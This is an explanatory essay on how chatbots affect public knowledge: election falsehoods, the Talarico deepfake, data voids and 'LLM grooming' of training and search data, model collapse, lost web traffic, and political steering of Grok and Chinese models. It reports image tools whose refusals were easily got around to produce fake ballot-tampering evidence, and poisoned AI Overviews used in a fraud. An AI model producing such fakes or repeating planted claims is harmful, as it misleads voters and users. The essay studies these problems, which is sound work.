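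The same companies' tools produced fake evidence for these claims much more readily. Every tool the Brennan Center tested made convincing false content, including a picture of someone stuffing ballots into a drop box and a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Some refusals were easy to get around. The video company Runway's tool drew a scene of ballot tampering but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail, and Gemini put the ballots back when the testers asked.

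When the testers repeated their requests in October, ChatGPT produced only cartoons, which are unlikely to fool anyone. But Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its pictures, and Meta AI made a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April. So a person who asks a chatbot whether voting machines are rigged will probably get a good answer, but may later see a fake picture of rigging that another user made with the same chatbot.

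### The Talarico video

Well-known conspiracy theories are an easy test for chatbots, because journalists and officials have spent years refuting them. A false video from October 2026 shows what can happen before anyone has had time to refute a claim.

On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared in which a man claimed to be a former student of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, and accused him of misconduct. The accusation was false and the video was probably AI-generated. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, more than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Graphika and other researchers connected it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group with a long record of fake whistleblower videos. The group had made a similar false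 accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, in 2024.

The next morning, the monitoring company NewsGuard asked several chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI Overview repeated the false claim. The AI Overview cited sources, but none of them mentioned the matter.

In one sense the answer to NewsGuard's question was yes, because a man in a video had accused him. But a useful answer would have added that the video came from an anonymous account and that nobody had confirmed the accusation. Both facts were available on the first morning, and the chatbots could have said, without waiting for a finished fact-check, that their only evidence was a day-old post.

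On 21 October, Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) reported that the real Zyon Lewis said he was not the man in the video, who had used his identity. By then the accusation had been online for roughly a day, with little or no reliable material to contradict it.

The case shows that chatbots can repeat a propagandist's claim within a day, but it does not show how many people they misled. The 850,000 views were of the video on X, and nobody has published how many people asked a chatbot about it or saw the AI Overview. The Council on Foreign Relations' article argues that chatbots helped the claim reach a much broader audience than a social media post could, but gives no count to support this. Many of those who asked had presumably already seen or heard about the video. For them, the harm would be that a chatbot falsely confirmed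 the claim when they tried to check it.

### Data voids or planted material?

The day without a rebuttal was a data void. A simple calculation shows why such gaps matter. If there are f false pages and r reliable pages on a subject, the false share is:

f / (f + r)

Suppose a propagandist publishes 50 false pages on a subject. If 1,000 reliable pages already exist, about 5% of all the pages are false. If only five exist, the share is 91%, and if none do, it is 100%. Search engines also rank pages by quality, so a single article from a trusted newspaper may outweigh all 50, but ranking can't help if no reliable article exists.

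Many researchers have proposed a more worrying explanation, that chatbots use propaganda because propagandists deliberately publish material for language models to absorb. This is often called LLM grooming. The material can enter a model's training text, or a chatbot can find it when searching the web to answer a question. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites, in 33% of their answers to relevant questions.

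Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, doubted that figure. They objected that NewsGuard had not published its full list of questions, had used obscure ones, and had counted some answers that flagged the claims as disinformation. Working from Manchester and Bern on 22 April 2025, they put 13 questions to four chatbots, using four separate sessions of each chatbot in each city. Of the 416 answers, only 21 (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers cited Pravda sites, but only four of those used the citation to support a falsehood.

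The 34 citations came almost entirely from narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories, such as ones about supposed biological laboratories in Armenia. Alyukov and colleagues argued that successful grooming would have produced citations for all kinds of questions, including those on widely debunked claims. They concluded that the chatbots had cited these sites because better sources were lacking.

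This is good evidence that the Pravda network had not overwhelmed reliable sources on popular subjects. It is weaker evidence about whether planting works, because a sensible propagandist would plant material where there is no competition, and the citations would then cluster on obscure subjects, as they did. Data voids explain where chatbots are vulnerable, and planting is one way to exploit those voids, so evidence for voids is not evidence against planting. Alyukov and colleagues note that someone can also create a void artificially.

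Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, reports on an alleged fraud in Oregon. The FBI says a man used false material in Google's AI Overviews to pass himself off as a professional American football player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women. The false material would have had little competition, because reliable writers had no reason to write about a football career that never happened.

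Propagandists can also invent a claim and repeat it across many sites. The Italian outlet Decode39 describes a false story that Human Rights Watch had reported that 450 Ukrainians died each month crossing the Tisza river to avoid conscription. NewsGuard traced the story to a Russian influence operation and found it on 11 sites in the Pravda network. A reader who looked it up might have mistaken the 11 copies for independent reports.

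The Talarico case fits data voids well, but it makes them look more dangerous than the Pravda citations did. Alyukov and colleagues found their examples by asking about subjects that few people would look up. Talarico was a candidate in a race that could have decided control of the Senate, and there were many articles about him, but no reliable one about that particular accusation. A data void can therefore occur even on a very popular subject, when people are most curious about it.

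There is little evidence that Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots. A video that attracts 850,000 viewers has already reached a large human audience, and the Council on Foreign Relations' article says the group may have benefited from the chatbots only incidentally. The group's intention makes no difference to a user who gets the false answer, but it matters for the remedy, because shutting down propaganda networks would still leave subjects with so little coverage that a rumour spread in good faith could mislead chatbots just as well. Chatbots could instead warn users when the sources on a subject are few, new or anonymous, as many search engines already do.

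The evidence that training text influences chatbots is better when a government controls most of what people publish in a language. According to NPR, a study in *Nature* found that models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers found the same pattern in other countries with little media freedom. Such governments censor their media mainly to influence their own citizens, so the effect on chatbots may be a by-product.

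### Can chatbots correct false beliefs?

Costello and colleagues found in experiments that a chatbot can use the same ability to argue people out of a conspiracy theory as into one. A Caltech-led team tested a cheaper method, pre-bunking, which warns people about a false claim before they encounter it. The team gave a model verified facts about elections and a prompt written by experts, and it wrote short articles against five common myths about the 2024 election. More than 4,000 registered voters read a persuasive article in favour of one of the myths. Some also read the AI-written warning about that myth, and others read an AI-written article on an unrelated subject.

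The warnings reduced the damage that the myths did to people's confidence in elections. The effect held among supporters of both parties and was still measurable a week later. Warnings that the model wrote alone worked as well as those that people had helped to revise, so an election office could respond to a data void by publishing a warning within minutes of hearing a rumour. The office would still need to know the truth, and in Talarico's case, finding the real Zyon Lewis was the slow part.

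In both sets of experiments, researchers told the model what to argue and gave it an audience. In ordinary life, people who believe a rumour have to decide to ask a chatbot about it. On social media, someone else can ask for them in public. De la Fuente and colleagues write that language models have become a primary tool for fact-checking there, and their results suggest that the replies would usually be right about old rumours in text. Replies about a new rumour or a suspicious photograph deserve much less trust, given the Talarico case and the chatbots' failure to recognise AI-made images.

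### What would people have read otherwise?

The net effect of chatbots on falsehood is roughly:

share of chatbot answers that mislead − share of misleading answers from whatever the chatbot replaced

Most audits measure only the first term. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tried to measure both. They asked six chatbots and four search engines two questions about each of 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread since December 2025. One question was neutral, and the other assumed the story was true.

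The chatbots correctly debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They left the stories unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. This comparison favored the search engines, since a page of results counted as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. A page with one good link and several false ones passed, although a hurried reader might well have clicked a false one.

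The AI summaries above search results did worse than the links below them. Google's summaries debunked most of the false stories, but Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of the ones they addressed. Google objected that the questions were rare and unrepresentative. The results may already be out of date for NPR's questions, since Microsoft no longer shows summaries for the failed queries NPR sent it. Fixes like this will also make the companies score better on a repeat of the same test than on new questions.

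NPR compared what the tools displayed, which may differ from what people learn. When asked whether thousands of wounded Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. The answer didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that no government had confirmed the story, and some readers would have stopped before then. People who use a search engine may not read carefully either. To find out who learns more, researchers would have to assign people at random to a chatbot or a search engine and then test what they know.

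For questions about how to vote, the best alternative to a chatbot is the state's election website. People who would have gone there are worse off asking a chatbot, even one that is right 95% of the time, but people who would have asked on Facebook may well be better off. A chatbot can also send people to the official site, but in States United's tests ChatGPT mentioned it in only 39.4% of its answers. The exception was the question of where to vote, which ChatGPT could not answer without more information about the voter. It mentioned the official site in 88.2% of its answers to that question.

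## Could shared knowledge decay even if nobody intends to deceive?

Shared knowledge could decay without anyone lying. Language models could get worse by learning from one another's output, people could stop publishing what they find out because fewer readers visit their websites, and readers could stop checking what they read. Each of these has some evidence behind it, mostly from small experiments or single websites. Nobody has shown that a whole society knows less as a result, and the best-known economic model of a collapse depends on a quantity that nobody has measured.

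### Models that learn from models

Developers train LLMs largely on web text, and LLMs now write a good deal of it. Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, credit Shumailov and colleagues (2024) with demonstrating this in models that gradually lost the rarer parts of their training data.

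A simple case shows why this happens. Suppose people's heights follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell-shaped curve. A program draws M heights from the curve, fits a new curve to them, throws the old curve away and starts again from the new one. The standard maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance, which measures how spread out the heights are, is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. Because that mean sits in the middle of the sample, the estimate comes out slightly too small, on average by a factor of 1 − 1/M. After t generations:

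expected variance = (1 − 1/M)ᵗ × original variance

With M = 100, each generation loses 1% of the variance on average, which leaves an average of about 37% after 100 generations. A typical run keeps only about 13%, because a few runs that keep much more raise the average. Correcting the estimate for its bias would keep the average at 100%, but the typical run would still fall to about 36%.

Larger samples slow this greatly. With a million heights per generation, the expected variance would take about 700,000 generations to halve. But even a large sample can miss the rarest facts. If a fact appears in one sentence out of every M, a random sample of M sentences misses it with probability (1 − 1/M)ᴹ, which is again about 37%, however large M is. A model trained only on that sample cannot recover the fact.

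Keeping some of the original data changes the result. Suppose 10 of every 100 heights always come from the original curve. Ignoring small shifts in the mean, the variance then follows this rule:

next variance = 0.99 × (0.1 × original variance + 0.9 × current variance)

It settles at about 91% of its original value. Real training is closer to this case than to the first, because old human writing does not vanish when new AI writing appears. But old writing cannot cover new events or software, so training also requires new human writing.

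Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether having several different models also helps. They divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. In each round, they pooled everything the copies wrote, shuffled it, and trained each copy on an equal share. They measured how well the models still predicted real text.

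The single model did best at first because it was trained on all the data, but it deteriorated quickly. Over ten rounds, groups of four had the best average score. Groups of 16 started badly because each copy was trained on so little data, but they improved over time. Mixing 10% original text into each round also reduced the collapse, though by less than using several models did. When a single model was used, larger models collapsed more severely.

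These models had at most about 355 million parameters, while the leading ones probably have trillions, and in the main experiment they learned only from model output, which no sensible developer would arrange. Hodel and West also gave their models separate data to make them differ. Competing companies train on much of the same web, so five companies' models may vary much less than five models in the experiment. The experiment is a good reason to want several independent models, but it is weak evidence that collapse is under way.

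### Answers without visits

People who publish what they know usually want readers, either to earn money or to be useful. Search engines used to supply those readers. According to The Blog Herald's *Zero-click Google searches passed two-thirds in early 2026* (2026), the research firm SparkToro estimates that 49% of Google searches ended without a click on any website in 2019, 60% in 2024 and 68% in early 2026. Google was answering simple questions on its own page long before it used LLMs. If the share had kept rising at its 2019–2024 pace, it would have reached about 65% by 2026, which leaves only three percentage points to attribute to AI.

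An experiment can show what would have happened without AI, which a trend line can't. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), 1,065 American users spent two weeks with a browser extension that hid Google's AI summaries for some of them, chosen at random. Google offered a summary for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people clicked on 0.38 ordinary results on average when they saw the summary and 0.61 when they didn't, a 38% reduction. (PPC Land reports 39.8% from a revised version of the paper.) If other searches normally produce about as many clicks as these do without a summary, websites lose roughly 16% of their clicks overall.

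Google has claimed that the remaining clicks are more valuable. Researchers writing in ProMarket report no difference in how long people stayed on the pages they opened or how often they left immediately. People who saw the summaries also didn't search more often or find searching easier.

Google's AI Mode, which replaces the list of links with a conversation, has a larger effect. It reduced click-through to other sites by 18.8 percentage points in a 1,100-person experiment by Stephanie Wang and colleagues, described in Lazuk (2026), *Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals"*.

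The measured effect on Wikipedia is smaller. Google introduced AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024 but did not begin introducing them in the European Union until 2025. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) therefore compared search visits to about 500,000 English articles with visits to their German versions. Average monthly visits fell by about 16% for the English articles after the change, but also by 11% for the German ones, so most of the fall probably had some other cause. The remaining difference was 5.45% (4.82% in a comparison with French articles), or about 100 million visits a month.

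Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's readers are American, so the effect on people who could see the summaries was probably larger than 5%. The data end in December 2024, when Google showed summaries less widely. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the use of referrals as the measure.

Commercial publishers report much bigger losses, but without a comparison group. Southern's *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%* (2026) covers the company's November 2026 statement about its visits from ordinary Google results. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and that it cut 21% of its staff. AI Overviews did not exist for the first two of those three years. Clarkson-Bennett's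 *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing* (2026) argues that readers were already losing the habit of going directly to publishers' sites, and that AI is not the root cause.

### Fewer questions in public

Contributions are a better measure of shared knowledge than visits, because a site can lose visits without losing any knowledge. The clearest fall in contributions is on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Kallel and El Louadi report that, according to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024), the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites and to places where access to ChatGPT was restricted. The decline has continued since. When a programmer gets an answer in a private chat instead, others who later have the same problem can't read it.

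The evidence elsewhere is less clear. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study of recent, popular Wikipedia articles by Lyu and colleagues (2025). The articles most similar to ChatGPT's writing lost more readers than the others, but the evidence that people edited them less was weaker. Google's AI Overviews seem to have increased the number of comments and commenters on Reddit at first, perhaps because they link to Reddit so often. Most of that gain disappeared after AI Mode arrived.

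### An economic model of collapse

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this worry mathematically in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and specific knowledge, such as what is wrong with a particular patient. Specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge. People who make an effort to learn produce both kinds, but they personally benefit only from the specific kind they produce. For example, a programmer who tracks down a strange bug gets a working program and, as a by-product, learns something that could help others.

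AI gives people specific advice, so they make less effort and produce less of the by-product. General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. The stock of it therefore follows this equation:

1/X_next = 1/(X + λ·I·e) + Σ²

X is how precisely the community knows the things everyone needs, and e is each person's effort. I is the number of people who pool their knowledge, λ is how much public knowledge a unit of effort yields, and Σ² is how much the world changes from one period to the next. More accurate AI lowers e, which lowers X. The lower X then reduces e further, because effort is worth less to people who have little general knowledge to apply it to.

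Whether this spiral can end at zero depends on the elasticity of effort, ε, which is the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for it falls by 1%. When the stock of knowledge, X, is small, keeping it from shrinking takes effort in proportion to X², but people supply effort in proportion to X^(ε/2). If ε is greater than 4, the effort people supply falls faster than the effort needed as X shrinks. Knowledge then collapses to zero if it starts too low, and from any starting point once AI is accurate enough.

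An elasticity of 4 is high, since it means a 10% cut in the reward for learning makes people reduce their effort by about a third (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). If the elasticity is below 4, knowledge doesn't suddenly collapse, because any stock above zero moves towards a stable positive level. But knowledge can still decline gradually, because more accurate AI lowers that level and pushes it towards zero if accuracy increases without limit.

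Nobody has measured ε. Kallel and El Louadi expect it to vary between occupations, because licences, liability and professional pride give doctors and engineers reasons to keep learning even when a machine answers well. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that each generation in the model makes one choice and disappears, leaving no older people to teach the young, and argues that including them would change the result.

 

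Two of the model's other assumptions seem too strong. A patient can benefit from the right pill without understanding the disease. Some general knowledge also hardly goes out of date, so the model fits software, where last year's answers may no longer work, much better than it fits arithmetic.

Sharing knowledge more effectively also makes collapse less likely, and it raises welfare in every case that Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar consider. They show that deliberately making AI advice less accurate could help too, but Kallel and El Louadi doubt that any company would voluntarily make its product worse. If AI itself adds even a little general knowledge in each period, the stock of general knowledge can't settle at zero, though it could still settle at a low level.

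### Relying on the same source

People could stop examining knowledge even while it stays available. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) observe that search engines gave people documents to judge, whereas chatbots give them a finished answer. They use the word "epistemia" for the resulting "feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment".

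*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) argues that relying on LLMs harms groups as well as individuals. Hila argues that LLMs can pass on reliable information but not the understanding behind it, so people who depend on them end up with fewer reasons for what they believe. For example, an engineer who can derive a bridge's load limit knows why the number is right, while a colleague who gets it from a chatbot can only point to the chatbot's reliability. The reasons behind a society's beliefs are spread among its members, so if enough people stop learning them, few will be able to tell when an LLM is wrong.

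Individuals can become more accurate while the group becomes less so. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all copy a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, the majority will also be right only 90% of the time, because everyone makes the same mistakes. A chatbot that was right 99% of the time would improve the group's accuracy as well. Real people's errors are not independent, since neighbours often read the same newspaper, so the loss would usually be smaller than in this example.

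*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a more elaborate version. People keep adjusting their beliefs towards those of their contacts, while an AI system learns from everyone's beliefs and feeds a summary back. If the system updates too quickly, it mostly learns from opinions it has already influenced, and no choice of training data reliably improves accuracy across different kinds of society. Local sources that specialise in one topic do improve accuracy, and replacing them with a single global system makes people worse informed about at least one topic. The result is purely theoretical, but it gives another reason to want several independent sources.

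### Experiments on reliance and sameness

Kallel and El Louadi describe an experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) in which people wrote essays with or without an LLM. Most of the LLM users could not quote from their own essays afterwards, and LLM users did worse than the others when they later had to write unaided. The study was small and short, and it is not surprising that people would forget essays they had done little to write. According to Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, the essays written with an LLM were also much more alike.

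Search results show a similar narrowing. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) reports that, across 2.8 million results, AI answers were less varied than traditional ones in every category of information and cited fewer highly credible sources. Adding references made people trust the AI answers more, which is worrying if few people open the references, as the click experiments suggest.

People don't trust everything AI tells them, though. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, those who had to use AI Mode trusted the information they found on Google less, and more of them turned to other search engines. Not clicking on links is also a poor measure of credulity, since someone who only wants to know when a film starts has no reason to read further.

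Uniform answers matter most when a question has several good ones. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT in 2023 to decide which library books depicted "sex acts", and a Khan Academy chatbot that gave a single meaning for the green light in *The Great Gatsby*. Teachers also give single readings, but these vary from teacher to teacher, while one chatbot can give the same reading to millions of students.

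### When AI adds knowledge

Relying on a source one cannot check is often sensible. Sailors use tide tables without deriving them, and most patients cannot evaluate their doctor's reasoning. Kallel and El Louadi point out that in Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates worried that writing would make people forgetful, but they also note that writing stores the results of reasoning, while AI can do the reasoning itself. Such trust is reasonable if somebody, or something, still catches the source's mistakes.

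In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean can now do much of this. The program checks every step of a formal proof, so readers need not trust whoever wrote it. AI systems now write proofs for such programs to check, and they have also found new methods that anyone can verify. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar cite a 2022 study by Fawzi and colleagues, in which an AI system discovered faster ways to multiply matrices, the grids of numbers used throughout computing.

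These results counter the claim that AI only recycles what people already know. They only partly address Hila's point, because a theorem can be certain without anyone understanding why it is true. Most subjects also have no equivalent of Lean. Biologists can test the protein structures that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts, but only in the laboratory, and no program can verify a history of the French Revolution. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar accept that AI can generate real knowledge where checking is automatic, but expect more trouble where checking is slow or costly.

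### How to tell decay from change

The fall in questions on Stack Overflow could mean programmers are sharing less knowledge, or that they are sharing it in company documents and other places researchers cannot see. Kallel and El Louadi propose several measurements that would help distinguish these explanations. The last row of the table adds a test of people's own skills.

| Measurement | Result that suggests decay | Result that suggests change |
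|---|---|---|
| Contributions across public sites and private records | The total falls | The total holds up but moves elsewhere |
| Use of the time that AI saves | People publish less of everything | People publish work on harder problems |
| Number of contributors | Experienced people leave | The same people contribute in new ways |
| AI answers where public discussion has dried up | They get worse | They stay as good or improve |
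| People's ability to find errors without AI | It falls | It holds steady |

The quality of AI answers is the most informative of these, because the theory of collapse predicts that it will eventually fall and more optimistic theories do not. Overall scores would be a poor test, since models keep improving for other reasons. Researchers could instead ask one model about software released before and after programmers stopped posting questions publicly, matching the products for popularity and the quality of their official manuals. If the model did much worse on the newer software, the missing public answers would be a likely cause.

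Even if the knowledge has only moved from public forums to chatbots, the public has less access to it. Anyone can read an old answer on Stack Overflow, but when programmers take their problems to a chatbot, the company that runs it keeps the record.

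## Can companies and governments steer opinion through the models they control?

Companies and governments can change what a chatbot tells people about politics, and some have done so. It is much less clear that this changes what people think. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, quiet steering barely moved opinion. But the participants also read and heard plenty from other sources, and most of the other reasons for reassurance also depend on people having such sources.

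### Where a model gets its views

A developer first influences a model's views by choosing its training text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the model's developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of the training text, partly because Russian law suppresses opposing views on some subjects. Leaving the propaganda in would also have influenced the model, so no choice of text is neutral. In post-training, the developer rewards some answers over others, and the system prompt then adds instructions to every conversation.

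When a chatbot searches the web, the pages it finds also affect its answer. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, gave models state media articles to draw on when answering questions about territorial disputes. The answers shifted towards the claims of the country that published them, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreigners.

| Where a slant can enter | Who controls it | What outsiders can see |
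|---|---|---|
| Training text | The developer, and anyone who publishes a lot of free text | Very little, for most commercial models |
| Post-training | The developer, and governments that regulate it | Its effect on the answers |
| System prompt | The company running the chatbot | The wording, if the company publishes it |
| Retrieved sources | The search provider and the publishers | The links, if the chatbot displays them |

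The system prompt is the easiest of these to change. A new one takes minutes to write and can affect every user at once, while retraining a model takes far longer.

### Grok's changing politics

For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, kept bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. A baseball podcast got such a reply when it asked for a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’* (2025). Grok belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI, and Musk had accused South African politicians of pushing for such a genocide.

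xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt, made at about 3:15 that morning, which told Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. Whoever made it had got around the company's review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February. The company promised to publish its prompts, change its reviews and monitor Grok around the clock, SpaceDaily reported. If xAI's account is accurate, one person, or a very small group, could change Grok's answers for everyone on X overnight. If it is inaccurate, the company did this on purpose.

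Other changes were official. Fortune (2025) reports that in July xAI instructed Grok to assume that some information from the media was biased. Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) recounts that when Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates.

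The New York Times tested the prompts more systematically by putting 41 political questions to Grok under the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Changes in the answers can be attributed to the prompts if the underlying model stays the same. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, mostly on government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). Musk could clearly change Grok's politics, but not very precisely.

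A published prompt can also look more neutral than the model's answers. Grok 4's prompt, reproduced in *Don't Change My View* (2025), allowed it to pursue "a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" on some loaded political questions. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared Grok 3's answers about abortion in February 2026 with Grok 4.3's in July. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its first answers. The newer version was more likely to answer conservatives, and the content of its answers changed substantially. Grok was also the only system tested whose answers about gun control matched the views the user had expressed on abortion. Such matching would push users towards their own side's opinions rather than Musk's. The audit could not determine whether xAI intended the changes.

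xAI's model also writes an encyclopedia, Grokipedia. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compared its biographies of 1,022 American politicians with Wikipedia's. The Republican biographies were further to the right on average, while the Democratic ones had not moved. In one example, Grokipedia introduced the governor of Ohio as a "longstanding pro-life advocate" before describing the abortion ban he signed. A program that classifies political text was almost certain that the author of that sentence supported conservatives. It was surely too confident, since a critic could describe the governor in the same words, but an average over a thousand biographies is harder to dismiss.

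### Censorship in Chinese models

The Chinese government regulates what models may say. Rules that took effect on 15 August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Companies must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms before releasing any service that could influence public opinion. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports that 238 services completed the filing in 2024.

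Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. A refusal at least alerts the user that something is missing, but the models also gave false answers. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist.

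Some of this may come from the training data rather than from Chinese developers' choices, because decades of censorship have removed a great deal from the Chinese web. To test this, Pan and Xu repeated the questions in English. Models refused more often in Chinese, but the language mattered much less than whether the developer was Chinese. The Chinese models also refused much less often on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology isn't the main explanation for their refusals.

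The less sensitive questions do not rule out training text as the cause, because the sensitive material is what censors have deleted. But a model trained on too little text about an event would probably guess, as DeepSeek did with Kalai's birthday. Frequent refusals look more like the result of a rule. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the test that predates the regulations, refused least, though its academic origins might also explain that. Pan and Xu caution that they have not proved the regulations caused the refusals, but no other explanation fits as well.

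### State media in everyone's training text

China's government also influences models that it does not regulate. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese part of a public training dataset for passages from news that the state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mention some political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of them.

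Waight and colleagues measured the effect by giving Llama 2, an older open-weight model, extra training on Chinese text. After it was trained on 6,400 scripted news articles, its answers were more favourable to China's government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. Other state-controlled news and random Chinese web pages had a similar but weaker effect. The original model's answer was that China was an autocracy, but the retrained model's answer, after 64,000 scripted articles, was that China was a democratic country.

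American commercial models behave as we would expect from this experiment. Research assistants who compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time, as expected by chance. In a test of 37 countries, models also tended to be more favourable to governments in the local language where the press was less free, though this is only a correlation. These commercial models are now old, but Waight and colleagues report replicating three of their six studies on the newest models at the time of publication.

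None of this requires anyone at an American company to favour Beijing. Publishers can even contribute by protecting their work. Li and colleagues found that government-controlled outlets supplied 39% of the state media pages in English training text in 2013 and 93% in 2025. (The count of state media includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC.) This sounds like a flood of propaganda, but state media of all kinds fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages over the same period. Multiplying the figures gives each group's share of the whole:

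controlled outlets: 0.39 × 0.36% ≈ 0.14% in 2013, and 0.93 × 0.19% ≈ 0.18% in 2025

independent outlets: 0.61 × 0.36% ≈ 0.22% in 2013, and 0.07 × 0.19% ≈ 0.01% in 2025

So propaganda grew only slightly as a share of the text, while independent public broadcasting almost disappeared from it. Li and colleagues attribute the recent part of this change to publishers blocking the programs that collect web pages. The problem is worse in languages with little text online. State media make up 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, and more than half of those come from controlled outlets.

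### Do models favour their home countries?

Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025), in *Do language models favor their home countries?*, asked four models in March 2025 to rate six world leaders from 1 to 5 on several policy areas. DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the American and French models did, especially in simplified Chinese. But it rated France's Emmanuel Macron higher than Xi, and it gave Taiwan and Japan the highest scores of the places it rated. The French model, Mistral, did not favour Macron more than the others did. Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was very positive about Volodymyr Zelenskyy, whom Musk was publicly criticising at the time.

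DeepSeek therefore shows home bias, but less than one might expect. The training text that models share, much of it in English, seems to influence a model's opinions more than its owner's nationality does. A score out of five may be a poor guide to what a model would write when someone asks about Xi at length.

Chang and colleagues also tested whether slanted models are more likely to agree with falsehoods. They told models to hold a particular opinion of a leader, then asked how far they agreed with false statements about that person, such as that Vladimir Putin rides bears. The more favourable the assigned opinion, the more the models agreed with flattering falsehoods. Their agreement with unflattering falsehoods was less predictable, perhaps because developers train models to avoid attacking people. If so, a government that uses chatbots for propaganda would have more success praising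 itself than smearing its opponents.

### The American neutrality order

President Trump signed an order on 23 July 2025 that restricts which LLMs federal agencies may buy. The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), requires the models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company can satisfy this requirement by disclosing its system prompt or similar documents, so it could apparently sell the government a slanted model if it were open about the slant.

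The guidance that followed, Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), lists what agencies should request from companies. Agencies must request items such as a usage policy and a summary of the model, which reveal little about the model's political leanings. They may also ask for system prompts, the results of bias tests, and any changes a company made to comply with a government "other than the U.S. Federal Government", which leaves out changes made to satisfy the U.S. government itself.

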